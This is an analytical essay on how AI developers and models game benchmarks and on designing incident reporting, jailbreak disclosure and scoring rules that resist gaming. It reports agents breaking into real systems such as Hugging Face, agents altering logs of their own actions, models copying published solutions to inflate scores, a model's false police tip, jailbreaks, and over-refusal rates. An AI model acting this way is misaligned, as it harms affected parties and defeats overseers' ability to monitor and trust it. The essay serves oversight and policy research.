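OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of the problems or their solutions from memory. OpenAI also reviewed 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a function with a particular name that the problem never mentioned. A model that remembered the original solution would know the name, but one that worked out its own solution could fail even if its code solved the problem.

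Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much this familiarity was worth. They disguised the software by renaming its files and functions, rearranging the code and rewording the problems, without changing what the programs did. If a model was relying partly on memory, its score should fall. As a check, they also disguised 110 newer problems that one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, can't have seen in training. Its score on those stayed at 17.27%, which suggests that the disguise doesn't make a problem much harder. (With so few successes, the check could easily miss a small effect.)

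*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a similar comparison using DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark. The researchers ran two models on 89 of its tasks and then on altered versions with slightly different requirements. The table shows what was left of each score:

| Model | Original tasks | Disguised or altered tasks | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini (SWE-bench Verified) | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
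| GPT 5.1 (SWE-bench Verified) | 44.6% | 36.2% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash (SWE-bench Verified) | 72.8% | 66.8% | 92% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (DeepSWE) | 83.8% | 68.0% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSWE) | 75.8% | 62.5% | 82% |

These models kept between three quarters and nine tenths of their scores. A fourth model kept 75%, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the problems with the strongest signs of leakage.

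Disguising the problems changed the gaps between models less than it changed their scores. DeepSeek-v4-Flash led GPT 5.1 by 28 points on the original problems and by 31 on the disguised ones. On DeepSWE, Kimi's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 8 points to 5.5. Familiarity with the test had inflated all of these scores, but it doesn't explain why some models did much better than others.

A lower score on a new test doesn't by itself show gaming, because the new test may be harder. VentureBeat reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark and zero on DeepSWE, but that difference doesn't show that the whole 39% came from gaming.

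OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement in February. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones.

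In October, a team including staff of Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, published a repaired version. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how they corrected or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks. They also dealt with a simpler form of cheating. The tasks come from public software that people have already fixed, so a system with internet access can look up the answer. One leading model had copied the published solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked the website hosting the solutions, it still solved 237 of them, or 68%. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, found the same problem at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Several models' scores fell when he cut off access to known solutions, and Cursor's own model was among the worst affected.

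With the tasks repaired and the internet blocked, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. Most of the progress on this benchmark was therefore real. Broken tests had lowered the scores, and copying had raised them. Even with the internet blocked, the models may have remembered some solutions from training. But *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared two leading models' successful solutions to its own newer tasks with the original programmers' code, and found too little overlap for copying from memory to be a likely explanation.

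### Choosing which safety tests to publish

No leaderboard obliges developers to publish a common set of safety results. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the documents developers publish to describe their models. Technical subjects appeared in more than 90% of them, while subjects critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half. The largest developers publish much more, but their coverage differs. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, including work by several outside organisations, while Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 was the most detailed on the behaviour of AI agents.

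These figures count subjects rather than results, so an outsider can't use them to tell whether a developer ran a test and left out a bad score or never ran the test. The same problem arises with developers that stay silent in Dye's model.

Choosing which tests to publish inflates scores in the same way as choosing the best version. Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests on a model that is equally good at all of them, so the scores differ only by chance. If it publishes only the four best scores, their average will be about 0.9 standard errors too high. New votes on Arena gradually correct an inflated score, but this average will stay too high unless somebody else runs the other six tests.

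A developer can also choose tests that are called safety tests but mostly measure general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability and found that the two rose together on many of the benchmarks. On those benchmarks, a developer can report progress on safety just by releasing a more capable model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges this danger and notes that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively in documents they write themselves.

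Dropping a test can be the honest choice, but outsiders may find it hard to tell when it is. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol. The timing looks convenient, but Dan and colleagues' repairs later showed that the criticism of the benchmark was justified. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic checked three versions of SWE-bench for problems that Claude Opus 4.7 seemed to have memorised, and left those out of its headline scores. That probably made the scores more accurate, though Anthropic itself decided which problems to leave out.

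## How incident disclosure can be designed against gaming

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law on reporting dangerous AI incidents, but state officials said the breach fell below the law's threshold. OpenAI notified the European Union, although European law may not have required it to. Designing a reporting rule involves choices such as which events count and who reads the reports, and a choice that makes one kind of evasion harder often makes another easier.

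### The rules in December 2026

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that the American state laws set different deadlines but cover nearly the same things.

| Where | Status | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | In force | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
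| New York (RAISE Act) | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| European Union (AI Act) | In force | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| US federal government | A White House demand with no statute behind it | Incidents involving the developer's models | Immediately |

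California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, according to Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. The changes included dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

A voluntary European code of practice is more exact about reporting deadlines than the AI Act. For example, it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

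The federal process began on October 9, 2026, after Anthropic reported its model's visa applications. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, announced that immediate disclosure was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, point out that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. The task force also has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The task force has since put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a way for developers to report incidents. Developers may obey even without a stated penalty, because the government had already shown with Fable 5 that it could force a product off the market.

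### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

All three state laws define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, which the breach did not cause, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

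Arnold and Llerena went through these conditions in July. They thought the breach might count as deception, but public reports didn't yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The condition about the test's purpose was arguably met, because the test measured hacking ability and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to establish.

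On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency services office told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research reported that some agents had worked on altering the logs of their own actions, which strengthens the case for deception. So under this definition, whether a developer has to report can depend on facts that only an investigation would uncover, which gives the developer another reason not to investigate.

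*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California's law was supposed to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. It produced no mandatory report about the most discussed AI incident of the year. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). It may be acting in the public interest, but it would also benefit, because its own disclosures would look less unusual if every developer had to make them.

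The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is broader, but it may not cover the breach either. The definition includes death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but this guidance isn't binding. Fischer and Presta report that the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. So even an inadequate report can be useful, because it gives a regulator something to ask about. But a regulator can't rely on getting a report if the developer isn't sure the law requires one.

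In September 2026, the think tank GovAI published a brief on such gaps, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, with seven recommendations for the states and the EU:

- Make developers report near misses.
- Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Make it easier to trace an AI agent to whoever is responsible for it.
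- Specify which data developers must keep.
- Try out safe harbours for early and candid reports.
- Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

### Which events count

Requiring reports only after someone is hurt gives developers an incentive to argue about harm, and the government learns little from the reports that it wouldn't have learned from the news. A rule that covers near misses produces information earlier, when a failure has done less damage and the developer has less to lose by admitting it.

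A near miss is hard to define. The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 describes it as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. An AI developer could find an enormous number of these. Anthropic's search in August flagged millions of records but found nothing else as serious as the break-ins. If developers had to report everything doubtful, officials would receive more reports than they could handle, and a developer could hide a bad case among thousands of trivial ones. But letting developers choose what to report allows them to leave out the bad case.

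Concrete triggers for disclosure would reduce both problems. Examples are an agent reaching the internet from a test without internet access, or using a password nobody gave it. Developers could summarise less important events every few months, which fits Arnold and Llerena's suggestion of periodic reports for much of this information.

The law needs to cover tests and internal use because many of the known break-ins of 2026 happened there. That evidence comes from AI itself, and it makes GovAI's recommendation to cover these events the easiest of the seven to defend. If the law exempted tests, a developer could also call almost any risky internal project a test. A rule can still treat a failure inside a test differently from a case where the model gets out of the test, such as when a model told to break into a fictional company breaks into a real one. This distinction answers the usual argument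 for an exemption, which is that tests are supposed to find failures and developers might run fewer of them if they had to report every failed test.

The federal guidance also covers training and testing, but Hoefer notes that its definition of a control incident excludes cases where an attacker's instructions were the main cause. The exclusion makes sense because a hijacked agent and one that exceeds its limits unprompted need different remedies, but it may also tempt developers to blame an attacker when the cause is unclear. Requiring developers to report both kinds of event, with evidence for how they classified each one, would give them less to gain from doing so.

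### Deadlines

Without a deadline for disclosure, a developer can always say it is still investigating. After one of OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

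A very short deadline can produce a bad report, because a developer that must explain a failure within hours will guess at the cause, probably in its own favour. Anthropic later corrected its hasty account of its break-ins. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a fuller report once the developer has dealt with the problem. The first notice could cover only what happened, when, and who was affected, so that the developer doesn't commit to an explanation.

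When a disclosure deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. Anthropic took about two months to find its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, and a 72-hour limit that began at discovery would not have shortened that delay. Such a limit might even discourage developers from looking for incidents. Under the federal rule for listed companies, the deadline starts even later. They have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after they decide that it is material to investors.

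A regulator can't sensibly punish a company for missing a deadline on something the company didn't know about. But the regulator can require a minimum amount of monitoring, and require each report to include the dates of the event and its discovery. Slow detection would then be visible even when the company reported promptly after discovery.

### What aviation does

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. GovAI's recommendation on sharing lessons is meant to prevent this kind of failure.

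The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA began to collect the reports instead. NASA has no power to punish pilots. Its analysts can phone the reporter with questions before they return the part of the form with the reporter's name and remove identifying details. Anyone can search the resulting database.

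The FAA also offers limited immunity. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The immunity covers only inadvertent violations by pilots who haven't been found in violation in the previous five years, and it excludes crimes and accidents. Pilots therefore have a good reason to report honest mistakes, even ones nobody else noticed, but can't use the system to escape punishment for deliberate recklessness.

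Danish air traffic controllers rarely reported their mistakes because they feared punishment and exposure in the press. A 2001 law required them to report, protected them from punishment for what they reported, and made the reports confidential. It also made it an offence to fail to report or to breach confidentiality. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from the Global Aviation Information Network, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

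Most of the 60-fold increase in Danish reports must have come from events that controllers had previously kept to themselves or thought too minor to mention, since flying obviously didn't become 60 times more dangerous. The law introduced the duty to report, the immunity and the confidentiality together, so the figures don't show which mattered most. They also don't show that flying became safer, though unreported problems are hard to fix.

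Both systems mainly protect individuals. A pilot gains nothing from repeating a mistake and could die from it, but a company may profit from the practice that caused a failure, so protecting companies is riskier. A separate FAA programme lets airlines avoid fines by promptly reporting and correcting their own violations. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines reported that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, and Southwest kept flying some of the planes for about another week before inspecting them. After two FAA inspectors exposed this, the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

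The closest equivalent of a pilot in an AI company is an engineer. A law modelled on Denmark's would protect engineers who report failures, both from the government and from their employers. Protecting engineers would be easier to justify than giving the company immunity, and it would help in disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissed researchers. California's law already protects some employees who report risks or violations.

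### Confidential near misses and public incidents

One objection to confidential reports is that they shield companies from the people they might harm. OpenAI's public disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. If OpenAI had told only a regulator, Anthropic might not have searched, and customers would have kept choosing between developers without knowing about the break-ins. A regulator can also grow too friendly with the industry, as in the Southwest case, and confidentiality makes that harder to detect.

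If developers publish every incident and near miss, the one that looks hardest for them will appear to be the worst. It will also write its reports with journalists and plaintiffs in mind. A reasonable compromise is to publish serious incidents under the company's name and keep near-miss reports confidential, but publish their lessons anonymously. In either case, the developer should directly notify anyone whose systems or data an agent has touched.

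Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers what to make mandatory and whether a regulator or another agency should run the system. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation suggests using a separate agency for confidential reports, because a developer is more likely to describe a near miss frankly to an agency that can't fine it.

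Under the hybrid arrangement, a developer can avoid publicity by calling a serious incident a near miss. The boundary between the two should therefore depend on facts that an outsider can check. For example, an incident could automatically become public if an agent enters someone else's system, however little damage it does. The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications would both qualify.

### When a safe harbour is worth offering

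A company that thinks only about money will compare the cost of reporting with the expected cost of silence. It should report when

chance of discovery > cost of reporting ÷ (cost if outsiders find out + fine)

Suppose an incident would cost a developer $10 million in lost business and lawsuits, whether the developer reports it or outsiders discover it. With California's maximum fine of $1 million for not reporting, reporting saves the developer money only if the chance of discovery is above about 91%. Raising the fine to $90 million would lower this threshold to 10%. A safe harbour that halved the cost of reporting would lower it to about 45% with the fine still at $1 million.

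A company that covers up an incident can lose more than the fine. Cruise also lost its permits, which did much more damage than what it paid. But a developer may worry about neither penalty if its incidents are hard to discover. Better tracing of agents, another of GovAI's recommendations, would raise the chance of discovery. When Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, five days passed before anyone said publicly whose agent it was. If victims could identify the developer immediately, staying silent would be much riskier for the developer.

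How much a safe harbour helps depends on what the developer fears. Fischer and Presta note that the main federal anti-hacking law requires proof of intent, a requirement that is difficult to apply when an AI system acts by itself. If the developer mostly fears private lawsuits, a regulator's promise of leniency won't help, because it doesn't bind a plaintiff.

In November, the White House task force advised federal agencies to limit liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent sells software for building apps, so this is a weak source for government policy. If the account is right, the advice reversed October's threats within about five weeks but would still not affect private lawsuits.

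Legislators could go further and limit the use of a report in court. In the United States, plaintiffs suing for damages after an air crash can't use the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, but they can use the facts it establishes. An AI law could likewise protect a developer's analysis of why its system failed, but not the logs. Engineers could then write honestly about the cause, and victims could still use the logs to prove what happened to them.

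IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from a policy institute, also recommends safe harbours. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith. Developers acting in bad faith would lose the remainder, but bad faith would be hard to prove when a developer has simply kept quiet.

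GovAI's suggestion to test safe harbours before adopting them widely seems right, since the best evidence for them comes from their use with pilots and air traffic controllers. The immunity they offer should at least depend on the developer reporting the incident before outsiders discover it, warning the victims and fixing the problem. It shouldn't cover a developer that knew of the danger and carried on.

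### Who decides how serious a failure is

Companies still write many of the definitions themselves. In September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. Such a framework can make disclosure more regular, but the company can revise it when it becomes inconvenient.

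The most detailed attempt at a common scale concerns jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic proposed it in June 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, and was developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how much more the attacker can do than with tools that are already widely available.
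- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack the technique helps with.
- Ease of weaponization: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

These are sensible questions, and a shared scale would make it harder for a developer to invent a flattering standard for each case. But the developer has an interest in every score, because a high one can alarm customers, oblige the company to act faster, or lead the government to intervene. Anthropic classed the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor while it was trying to restore confidence in the product.

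Anthropic had good support for this rating of the jailbreak that led the government to act, because the other models it tested could produce the same exploit code. Outsiders can repeat that comparison, which makes capability gain one of the better criteria. The score still depends on which tools the developer chooses for comparison. The same jailbreak will also score lower as publicly available models improve, even if it is just as useful to an attacker.

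Developers can influence discoverability more easily. A technique scores low if few people know about it, and a developer can keep the score low by forbidding the researcher who found it from publishing. That may be right until a fix is ready, but the score then partly measures the developer's control over information, and an attacker could still find the technique independently.

The June proposal also didn't explain how to combine the four scores. Suppose a jailbreak helps an expert with one terrible kind of attack, but takes weeks of work and remains secret. It would score high on capability gain and low on the other three, so its average would be moderate even though the potential harm might be enormous.

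Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, propose that developers publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer would need its leadership's approval to override the expert, and would have to publish how often it did so. This wouldn't prevent every lenient score, but a developer that overruled the expert unusually often would have to explain why. The same arrangement could work for incidents.

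### Flaws that outsiders find

A developer can't stay ignorant of a flaw by not looking for it if outsiders can look and have somewhere to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, by August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had any definite route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to join a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has already fixed.

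Other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a technique that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon and got only an automated reply. Google argues that these programmes are poorly suited to jailbreaks because jailbreaks take long-term work to fix, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave think some can be fixed quickly.

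Anthropic treats hacking jailbreaks much more openly than weapons jailbreaks. Anyone can report a hacking jailbreak for Fable 5 without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure on Anthropic after the government's order. If they are right, public scrutiny improved the reporting channel only for the kind of flaw that had caused a scandal. Another possible reason is that publishing details of a weapons jailbreak is more dangerous.

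In software security, CERT/CC, an independent centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has since 1988 taken reports of flaws, passed them to the affected companies and coordinated publication. A company gets a limited time to fix a flaw but can't keep it secret indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for AI, which would grade reports and publish how long each developer took to fix the flaws. They have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, but the software precedent is independent of their claims. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC. It is at an early stage and relies on developers to respond.

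Researchers would also need a safe harbour, because looking for harmful answers can violate a developer's terms of use. Unlike a company granted immunity, a researcher gains nothing if the flaw remains.

Outside reports matter even more for models that anyone can download and run, because no developer sees what they do. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent incident reporting partly for this reason. They cite a University of Toronto experiment in which such models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. If someone released a worm like that, the victims might be the only people who could report it.

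### Records and investigators

A duty to report does little if the developer can delete the evidence or never records it. The federal guidance asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did, find the underlying cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. The logs must be protected from both the agents and employees who are embarrassed by a failure.

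Requiring every developer to keep the same logs for the same period also addresses the fear of writing things down, because a company gains less by avoiding records. It can still avoid writing an analysis, so GovAI combines rules on data with independent investigations and plans to fix the failure. Detailed logs of conversations would threaten customers' privacy, so the strictest rules should probably apply to a developer's own tests and internal agents.

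Outside investigators can work only with what they are allowed to examine. METR and Redwood Research had the agents' records from the Hugging Face breach, but Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and corrected the failure. Those questions are among the most embarrassing for OpenAI and the most useful for preventing another breach.

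A developer that invites investigators can choose different ones next time. For serious incidents, a public authority should therefore choose the investigators and decide what they may examine. The EU's AI Office and California's attorney general are both investigating the Hugging Face breach. Both differ somewhat from the National Transportation Safety Board, which looks for causes and leaves punishment to others.

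### Counting failures against use

Arnold and Llerena note that existing reporting laws require little more than a date and a short summary, which isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. The main omission from GovAI's seven recommendations is a measure of use.

Rates need careful definitions too. Anthropic's first search implied that about one in 23,500 test runs was involved in a break-in. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and counted a wider range of actions, so the two rates don't show whose models or tests were safer. If a developer could choose which runs to include, it could halve its rate by adding an equal number of trivial runs.

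Reports should give separate rates for each kind of task, count only runs in which the failure was possible, and state what share of the records the developer searched. These measures suit mandatory reports better than voluntary ones. NASA warns that its aviation database can't show how often anything happens, because pilots choose what to report. Lemieux and Abouzeid make the same point about the AI incidents of 2026, which outsiders know about only because somebody disclosed them.

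In the table, the last column concerns whether the remedy works, since the evidence that the evasion happens is often much better.

| Evasion | Design feature against it | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Staying silent about a known failure | A duty to report, with protection for honest reports | Moderate: reports rose sharply in Denmark, but from individuals, not companies |
| Not looking for failures | Minimum monitoring, and reports that give the date of discovery | Weak: mostly theory |
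| Arguing that nobody was hurt | Mandatory reports of near misses | Moderate: long use in aviation, but little evidence on AI |
| Treating a real break-in as part of a test | Rules that cover training, tests and internal use | Weak to moderate: would have covered known cases, but untested |
| Calling a serious failure minor | Triggers based on facts, and an independent grader | Weak: proposals only |
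| Delaying until the investigation ends | A short factual notice, then a full report | Weak: supported by single cases |
| Losing or avoiding records | Required logs that staff and agents can't alter | Weak to moderate: OpenAI's records let outsiders correct its account |
| Limiting what investigators examine | A public authority that sets the scope | Moderate: established in aviation, untested in AI |
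| Silencing outsiders who find flaws | A clearinghouse with a time limit on secrecy | Moderate: decades of use in software, early trials in AI |
| Reporting totals that hide the rate | Separate rates by task, with the share of records searched | Weak to moderate: fixes a known error, but developers can still choose easy runs |

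## How public scores can be designed against gaming

Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare AI models tested this way to students taking a hard exam. A student who doesn't know the answer scores better on average by guessing than by leaving the question blank. Developers that tune their models for high scores teach them to guess too, so the models keep producing plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations.

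If a model's best guess has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and admitting ignorance earns 0. Guessing therefore never lowers the expected score, even when p is 1%. Kalai and colleagues' follow-up paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even that benchmark's marking instructions could put "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

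### Making wrong answers cost something

The remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" scores 0, then answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A designer who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds some threshold t should therefore set

L = t/(1 − t)

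For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure then gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for a threshold of 90%. Giving "I don't know" a score equal to the threshold and a wrong answer 0 creates the same incentive.

The company Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer in a test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) put 6,000 questions on law, health, software and other subjects to 36 models without web access, and told them it was better not to answer than to be wrong. Grok 4 and GPT-5 got the most answers right, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus, which got 36% right, came first because it made fewer errors. It scored only 4.8 out of a possible 100.

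Only three models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation of the score. But a user who loses as much from a wrong answer as she gains from a right one would be worse off with most of these models than with no answers, at least on questions this hard.

A model can still guess often and score well when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's model took first place even though it gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it didn't get right. It answered enough other questions correctly to offset the penalties.

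The size of the penalty also decides who wins among newer models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the test, had Claude Fable 5.1 in the lead for right answers at the start of November 2026, with 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon in the lead after penalties, with 54 points to Fable's 46. These figures imply that Fable answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. With the same answers, other penalties would give roughly these scores:

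| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

Someone who can easily check the answers might prefer Fable, while someone who can't should prefer Gemini. Publishing scores under several penalties would take no extra effort and would help both readers.

The last two rows may be unfair to Fable, which might have guessed less if the instructions had stated how heavily errors were penalized. The *Nature* paper therefore recommends stating the penalty in the question. It compared two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. When the instructions didn't mention marking, the older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, so o4-mini would rank higher on a conventional leaderboard. But when told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini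 guessed too and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini, which had led only because it was more willing to guess.

The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four leading models. The model answered each question twice and declined to answer if the two versions disagreed. With no marking rule stated, this cut GPT-5's share of right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer judged on accuracy would have rejected it. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 5 points to 28. When the question stated the rule, the method helped all four models at every penalty, including zero. (The result at zero means less than it seems, because there the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

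Telling the models the penalty didn't stop them from being overconfident. Without the extra check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that look up documents before answering, applies a penalty of 4 without telling the products. Users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be, so an unstated penalty better measures what customers get. A stated penalty is more useful for testing whether a model can adjust its caution.

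Models can learn to decline questions they would probably get wrong. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a small model that had rarely declined to answer learned to decline 55.2% of the questions in one factual test and 27.5% in an advanced science test, mostly ones it would otherwise have got wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could greatly reduce errors without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

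But a benchmark changes training directly only if developers train on it. Otherwise, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out, it works by influencing which models they release. Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate hallucination tests would be enough, so they want to change the marking of the benchmarks that developers already compete on. Artificial Analysis took a step in this direction in September 2026, when it counted its penalised test toward its general ranking of models.

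The company has also changed the scoring of a legal benchmark so that work containing a material hallucination, such as an invented precedent, gets no credit, however good the rest is. But a system that submits no work also gets no credit, so it still has nothing to lose by attempting an answer.

### Publishing harm and over-refusal together

Safety scores have a similar weakness. Take two invented systems:

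| System | Harmful requests it answers | Harmless requests it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 8% |
| B | 4% | 1% |

A ranks above B if the leaderboard shows only harmful answers, and below B if it shows only over-refusals. Choosing A over B results in 231 extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented on a service where 1% of requests are harmful, and about 9 on a service where 20% are.

No single combined score can be right for both services. It would be better to publish the two rates and let buyers apply them to their own users. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that gains in safety can reduce accuracy and that there is no framework for handling such trade-offs.

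A ranking that shows only one rate can put a system that hardly anybody would want in first place. For example, a system that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. Something close to this happened on Artificial Analysis' separate hallucination ranking, which counts wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model fails to get right. In August 2026, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B was first with 1%, presumably because it declined nearly everything it couldn't answer. Claude Fable 5 led on accuracy with 65%.

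Both rates also have to come from the same finished product. Otherwise a developer could measure harmful answers with its filters on and over-refusals with them off.

### Secret questions and fresh ones

If a test's questions are kept secret, developers can't train a model on them. But outsiders have to trust that the questions are sound, because they can't check them for mistakes. OpenAI could estimate that 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken because it could examine them. Secrecy also weakens as the test is used, because a model that runs on its developer's computers has to receive the questions there, and the tester relies on the developer not to keep them.

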